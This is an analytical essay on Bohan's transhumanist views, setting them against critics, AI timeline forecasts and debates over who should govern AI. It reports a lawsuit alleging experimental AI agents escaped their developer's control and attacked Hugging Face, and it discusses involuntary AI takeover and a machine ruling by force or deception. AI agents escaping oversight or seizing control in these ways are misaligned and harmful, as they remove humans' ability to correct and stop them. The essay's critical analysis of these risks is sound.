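The involuntary takeover scores as well as the two good futures on the five values Bohan says she most wants to preserve. Machines could be sentient, intelligent, adventurous, curious and inventive, and still have killed everyone to make room for themselves. Bohan surely would not want this, since her worst case is partly about an AI that does not value humans, and she told Booktopia that she hopes technology will reduce suffering and expand our capacity for empathy. But the five values do not include consent, kindness or justice. She needs at least one of these to explain why it matters how humans end, as well as what comes after.

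### Harrington's objection

Mary Harrington, a columnist at UnHerd, raised a related problem when she debated Bohan on 19 January 2023. In her opening remarks, Harrington (2023) defined transhumanism as the view that human nature deserves no special standing in culture or politics, and that people have a moral duty to improve on it with technology. She agreed with Bohan that the transhumanist era has already begun, but dated its start to the contraceptive pill. She argued that earlier medicine tried to repair what had gone wrong with the body, while the Pill interrupted normal fertility for the sake of individual freedom.

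Her main objection is that transhumanists cannot rely on moral safeguards, because those safeguards depend on the humanist view of the person that transhumanism rejects. She asks why anyone should object to a market in human organs, to infanticide, or to engineering the masses to be docile if people are just "ape-brained meatsacks", a phrase she takes from Bohan. She thinks only someone who holds that humanist view would find these repellent.

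Transhumanists often claim humanism as their own tradition. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that they tend to present themselves both as heirs of the Enlightenment and as breaking radically from humanity. Harrington thinks they cannot be both, and that attacking the humanist view of the person in the name of freedom or dignity is unlikely to have the intended result.

Her objection is too strong as she states it. We can object to hurting people because they can suffer, without giving their species special status. Immanuel Kant based human dignity on the capacity to reason and choose, and he thought any rational being would have that dignity. A transhumanist could take the same view and extend it to machines.

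But Bohan has found a real weakness, since some philosophers who base moral status on mental capacities, notably Peter Singer, conclude that killing a newborn is less serious than killing an older person. A standard based on suffering also handles the docile masses poorly, because they might be perfectly happy. Bohan's list handles that case better, because people engineered for obedience would probably lose their curiosity. But it includes no right to refuse, so it is a worse guide when machines replace people against their will. She could add such a right and remain a transhumanist, but she would then have to apply it to people who do not want her future.

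Harrington also argues that the benefits are shared unequally. She says the Pill produced a sexual marketplace that serves people at the top far better than the poor and vulnerable, who are more likely to become commodities themselves. She predicts that a cure for ageing would be extremely expensive and would help to concentrate wealth and power. She adds that it might require tissue from other people, and that rich, well-connected people are not the ones who sell eggs or rent out their wombs.

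The Pill is mixed evidence for this. It became cheap and common, which counts against her prediction about price, but a cheap product can still change society in ways that hurt some people more than others. Her point about selling bodies is stronger because those markets already exist. Inequality also threatens the best of the four futures. If only a rich minority could afford to become posthuman, and then controlled everything everyone else needed, a change the minority chose would displace everyone else against their will.

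### Bohan's replies

In her preface, Bohan anticipates hostile readers. In the passages Mudford quotes, she asks them to consider whether their discomfort comes from fear rather than righteousness, and whether there might be some truth in both perspectives. She also says she is "all ears to solid counterarguments", but Mudford thinks her tone suggests otherwise. Asking readers whether they are afraid does not answer Harrington, because fear would not make her argument any better or worse.

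Bohan replied more fully after the debate season, when she reviewed Harrington's book *Feminism Against Progress* for the online feminist journal Fairer Disputations. Her essay, *Going, Gone*, appeared in the journal's *Feminist Against Progress Symposium*. She concedes a good deal, agreeing that disposable relationships have flourished since people stopped treating childbearing as an imperative, and that technology played a major part. If civilisation could stand still in about 2023, she writes, she would support the project of a more embodied and connected life.

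But she thinks that it cannot stand still. In her view, arguments about contraception or abortion will not shape what comes next in history, because they are symptoms of "the rise of the machines", which people never really chose. She describes people as containers for minds, and minds as containers of information. Many of those minds, she says, are now working on "a new form of digital consciousness, where new rules may apply". She adds that she is not claiming a human mind can exist apart from its embodied context. This is more cautious than the book, where she expected digital minds and bodies.

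The idea of people as containers will not reassure Harrington, since a container can be thrown away once its contents are elsewhere. Bohan's main defence is also a prediction, which does not answer Harrington's moral objections, because they could all be right even if it comes true. Bohan ends by adapting the poet Philip Larkin's "Going, Going" to say that posthumanism was probably never intended but will happen soon.

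The essay is also in tension with the book's claim that people should aim for a superhuman future. Bohan writes that there is "so little we could control" once a digital superintelligence emerges, and she recommends better plans for human flourishing in case it does not emerge or is a long way off. The advice is sensible, but if control ends at that point, people's most important choices come before it, including whether to build a superintelligence.

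### Torres on digital eugenics

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) writes about Silicon Valley investors and founders and attacks the idea of replacing people with machines. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the more radical wish to eliminate biology altogether, either by uploading human minds or by creating autonomous AI to replace us.

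Torres's evidence that the second wish is popular is mostly anecdotal. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium on a "worthy successor" to humankind at a San Francisco mansion. These examples show that some people in the industry hold such views, but not how many. Governments carried out much of the old eugenics by force, through compulsory sterilisation, so the word "eugenics" fits a takeover that people resist much better than it fits adults choosing to change themselves.

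Torres argues that an uploaded copy of your mind would not be you. A computer could run two copies at once, and if both were you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. Since that is impossible, Torres concludes that nobody can upload a self. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls pressing the upload button a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

The argument shows that two copies cannot both be you, but it leaves open whether a single copy would be. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity may not be what matters. He thought that if you split into two people who both had your memories and character, neither would be you, but the split would be about as good as ordinary survival. Philosophers still disagree about this. Someone considering an upload could not settle the question by asking the copy, because the copy would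 remember pressing the button and feel sure that the upload had worked.

For Bohan, the answer matters more to people who hope to escape death by becoming digital, because they can succeed only if Torres is wrong. Those who want intelligence to outlast us can accept heirs who are not us, as parents do.

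## How soon she expects it and who should steer it

People who expect superintelligence in ten years rather than a hundred have less time to consider questions about heirs and uploads, and need to decide soon who will be in charge of it. Most of Bohan's remarks on timing come from 2022, and she sounded more worried as the year went on.

### From two decades to less than one

In April 2022 Bohan told RNZ that information technology advances in "S curves". A new technique typically improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off once engineers have used up the easy gains. Investors become overexcited when progress is fast and discouraged when it levels off, but by then another technique may have started to improve, so overall progress can stay steady or even accelerate. Bohan said the disappointments arose partly because the engineering was unexpectedly hard and partly because nobody can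 overhaul institutions or habits "overnight".

She gives a direction here but no dates. In that interview she made only one short-range forecast about AI's abilities, which the reporter paraphrased: seamless natural language processing was not far off. She was right about that, as ChatGPT came out seven months later.

Bohan was more specific when Celina Ribeiro interviewed her for The Guardian, in an article that Mind Matters (2022) dates to 4 June 2022. She said that ten years would change a lot and that twenty years were a "total event horizon", her term for what present humans cannot picture. That puts the horizon at about 2042. She also recalled that a biologist told her, "We're building God, you know," and that she answered, "Yeah, I know," though she added that the remark wasn't meant as religion.

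Later that month she gave Booktopia a much looser date, saying that "every model that we have" points to a big paradigm shift this century. That is too strong. The economist Charles Jones, for instance, has modelled how falling populations, which Bohan also expects, could end growth in living standards because fewer people would produce new ideas. AI might replace the missing researchers, but then the forecast depends on AI and is not independent evidence for it.

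In her 2023 essay, Bohan recalls being close to tears one summer's day in 2022 and asking herself whether she had less than ten years to live. She had long expected a world full of AI, but had felt protected by "the buffer of a couple of decades".

This was a question and a fear, not a forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. By those estimates, their risk of dying from it in that time is 5%. That is several times the ordinary risk for a healthy person in their thirties, so they have good reason to be frightened even though they should expect to live.

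These remarks seem to contradict the book, which sets superintelligence aside as too remote for newcomers. "Remote" could mean strange rather than far off, in which case there is no contradiction. Even so, a reader who was 30 when the book came out will be only 50 in 2042, and anyone using it to think about careers or children would want to know that Bohan could not see past that year. The simplest explanation is that the book records her earlier view. She wrote the introduction before she joined the institute, when she presumably still felt she had her buffer.

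### What forecasters expected by late 2026

Four years later, some forecasters thought the time was even shorter. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, its researchers Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

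Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. They projected the trend forward in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

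That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic. The group's forecasts have also shifted. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that it inferred in November. A surprise that large is a reason to trust the model less, but the surprise was how fast AI was advancing, so it gives little reason to expect more time.

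On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of social transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI's capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's capabilities on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

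The two groups disagree about how close AI is to doing research alone, but much of the apparent conflict arises because they are forecasting different things. A machine could outdo every scientist in 2028, and hospitals could still take until 2040 to change how they work. Bohan told Booktopia that AI would change everything "in short order", but her remark about institutions and habits puts her closer to Kapoor and colleagues than one would expect from that statement.

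But the gap between invention and adoption weakens her hope of rescue, because institutions delay benefits more reliably than they delay harms. A new drug has to pass trials before patients can benefit from it, while a criminal can use a stolen model without anyone's approval. If powerful AI arrives soon, its dangers could come years before much of the help she is counting on. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient for a related reason. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever developers do to make their own models safe.

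### What she would have people do

In the book's introduction and her 2022 interviews, Bohan calls on people to face the dangers openly, get through this century without a major setback, and add intelligence to the global system. Her call for openness is the easiest part to accept, and the book helps by explaining unaligned AI to readers who may have picked it up for the chapter on sex. The other two aims can conflict, because the machine that adds the most intelligence could also cause the worst setback.

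Which aim deserves more effort depends on the date. In 2022 it was reasonable to think that useful AI might come too slowly. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right, companies are now adding intelligence as fast as they can and need no encouragement, so almost all the remaining work is in preventing the setback. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Someone who accepts Bohan's whole argument for needing AI could agree, since people who want advanced AI eventually can still gain by waiting for a safer version.

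### Technologists or politicians

Bohan told RNZ that she would rather have people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos in charge of at least some of this technology than any world leader, giving Angela Merkel, Boris Johnson, Scott Morrison and Jacinda Ardern as examples. She said the technologists "actually have some robust understanding" of what they are unleashing. Ribeiro wrote in The Guardian that Bohan opposes regulation, but this is the reporter's paraphrase and may have lost a qualification. A person could distrust politicians and still want a law that made companies report accidents.

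Merkel is an odd name on that list, since she has a doctorate in quantum chemistry. More importantly, leaders don't need to understand a technology if they can hire people who do. Ministers who could not design an aircraft have overseen very safe airlines by giving expert inspectors the power to ground planes.

Nobody understands AI very well, as Bohan's own remark about reverse-engineering implies. Developers know far more than politicians about how to build and train a model, but they cannot predict everything it will do.

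Companies would not have good incentives even if they understood the risks perfectly. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain another $100 billion by releasing a new model. The release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion and bankrupts the company. The expected damage to the world is $500 billion, five times the possible gain. But the owners can lose only what their company is worth, so their own expected loss is about $10 billion. The better they understood the risk, the more clearly they would see that releasing the model is an excellent bet for them.

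Human extinction is different because the owners would die too. That should make them more careful, but competition weakens this incentive. An owner who thinks a rival will build the dangerous system anyway gains little safety by holding back. In a passage from the book that Mudford quotes, Yudkowsky similarly warns that other people are working on the "intrinsically easier problem" of building AI whether or not it is safe.

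A recent lawsuit bears directly on Bohan's preference. Musk and other technologists founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried about the dangers of AI, though Musk later left. California sued the company in November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That July, hundreds of its experimental AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, for about two and a half days. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

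A complaint gives one side's case, and a court may see the company's culture differently. But Bonta also says that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If that is right, the company understood the danger well and still failed to contain it. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding is the main qualification for steering AI.

### Whether governments would do better

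Bohan's best reply is that governments would be worse, because they are slow, rarely look beyond the next election, and put their own country first. Her four leaders illustrate the short horizons. Merkel had already left office when Bohan named her, and the other three had left by February 2023. Someone planning for a danger twenty years away might reasonably prefer a founder who will still be running the company.

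But voters can remove politicians, as they did Morrison a month after the interview, and they have no such power over Musk or Bezos. When a mistake could hurt everyone, it matters a great deal that someone outside the company can stop the person making it.

American policy in 2026 gives Bohan's reply some support. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Heath (2026) writes in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The government then directed a halt to foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took this as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a de facto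 licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so it was unclear which models the system covered.

Washington moved quickly, but it relied on personal discretion and acted partly in secret, so companies could not easily know the rules and the public could not judge them. The focus on foreign users also fits Bohan's complaint about tribalism, since an unsafe model can do as much damage when Americans use it, although a government worried about spies would see this differently. These problems are mostly arguments for published rules and independent review, and they do not show that companies should supervise themselves.

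Her hope that AI wealth could fund a basic income also depends on politicians. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost a little over $3 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the country's annual output. If AI made the economy a tenth larger, the government would have to tax nearly all of the extra output to pay for it. With much faster growth, it could tax a much smaller share.

Musk and Bezos cannot levy that tax, and might well have to pay a large share of it. Bohan talks about global wealth, but taxes are mostly national. If a company in California replaces office workers in Manila with AI, the United States can tax the profits, but the Philippines has to support the workers. Cheap AI could make a basic income affordable, but people whose labour nobody needs would have less power to demand one, because they could not go on strike.

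### Letting no human decide

Bohan told The Guardian that she would prefer no human to decide at all, though she added that this "might not go like that". Her preference follows from her low opinion of human minds. In her view, Musk's brain is as Palaeolithic as Merkel's.

Even if people build a machine to decide for them, somebody still has to choose its goals, judge whether it is ready, and settle whether anyone can take back control. Mudford asks whether humans who took this step would not, after all, be responsible for their own salvation. If humans are as unfit as Bohan thinks, they will probably also make mistakes in building the machine that replaces them as ruler, and these would be much harder to correct than a bad election result.

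Her preference also assumes that someone has worked out how to align AI with human values. Otherwise, putting a machine in charge could bring about her own worst case. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that companies were not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher, let alone an AI that governs. Bohan knows how much depends on alignment, but she offers no method for it in her introduction or her 2022 interviews.

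A more cautious version would hand over decisions a few at a time. Airline pilots let an autopilot fly most of the route because they can watch the instruments and switch it off. A government could similarly let AI manage a power grid but keep the right to overrule it, since engineers would soon notice a failure. Most political decisions are harder to check. People disagree about what a good immigration policy would achieve, so they could not easily tell whether a machine had found one. After twenty years of following good advice, officials might also lose the skill or nerve to reject bad advice.

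Mudford doubts that people would agree to any of this, and says he certainly would not hand over control. Whether their refusal was prudent or merely tribal, a machine that ruled against their wishes would have to use force or deception, and neither fits Bohan's hope for kinder minds.

### Buying time

Slowing AI development would make the choice between companies, politicians and machines less pressing. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wants them to share "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make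 up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work.

Kokotajlo has the kind of technical understanding that Bohan values in Musk and Bezos, and it has led him to ask governments to take more control over AI companies. The plan's date is also close to her twenty-year horizon, so it would restore most of the buffer she felt she had lost. The plan is compatible with her view that civilisation cannot stand still, because AI would keep improving, though over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

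Bohan could object more forcefully that the plan relies on global diplomacy, which she thinks humans are bad at. Rival governments would have to accept inspections of a technology that each hopes will make it stronger. Kokotajlo is not very hopeful either, but he told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".
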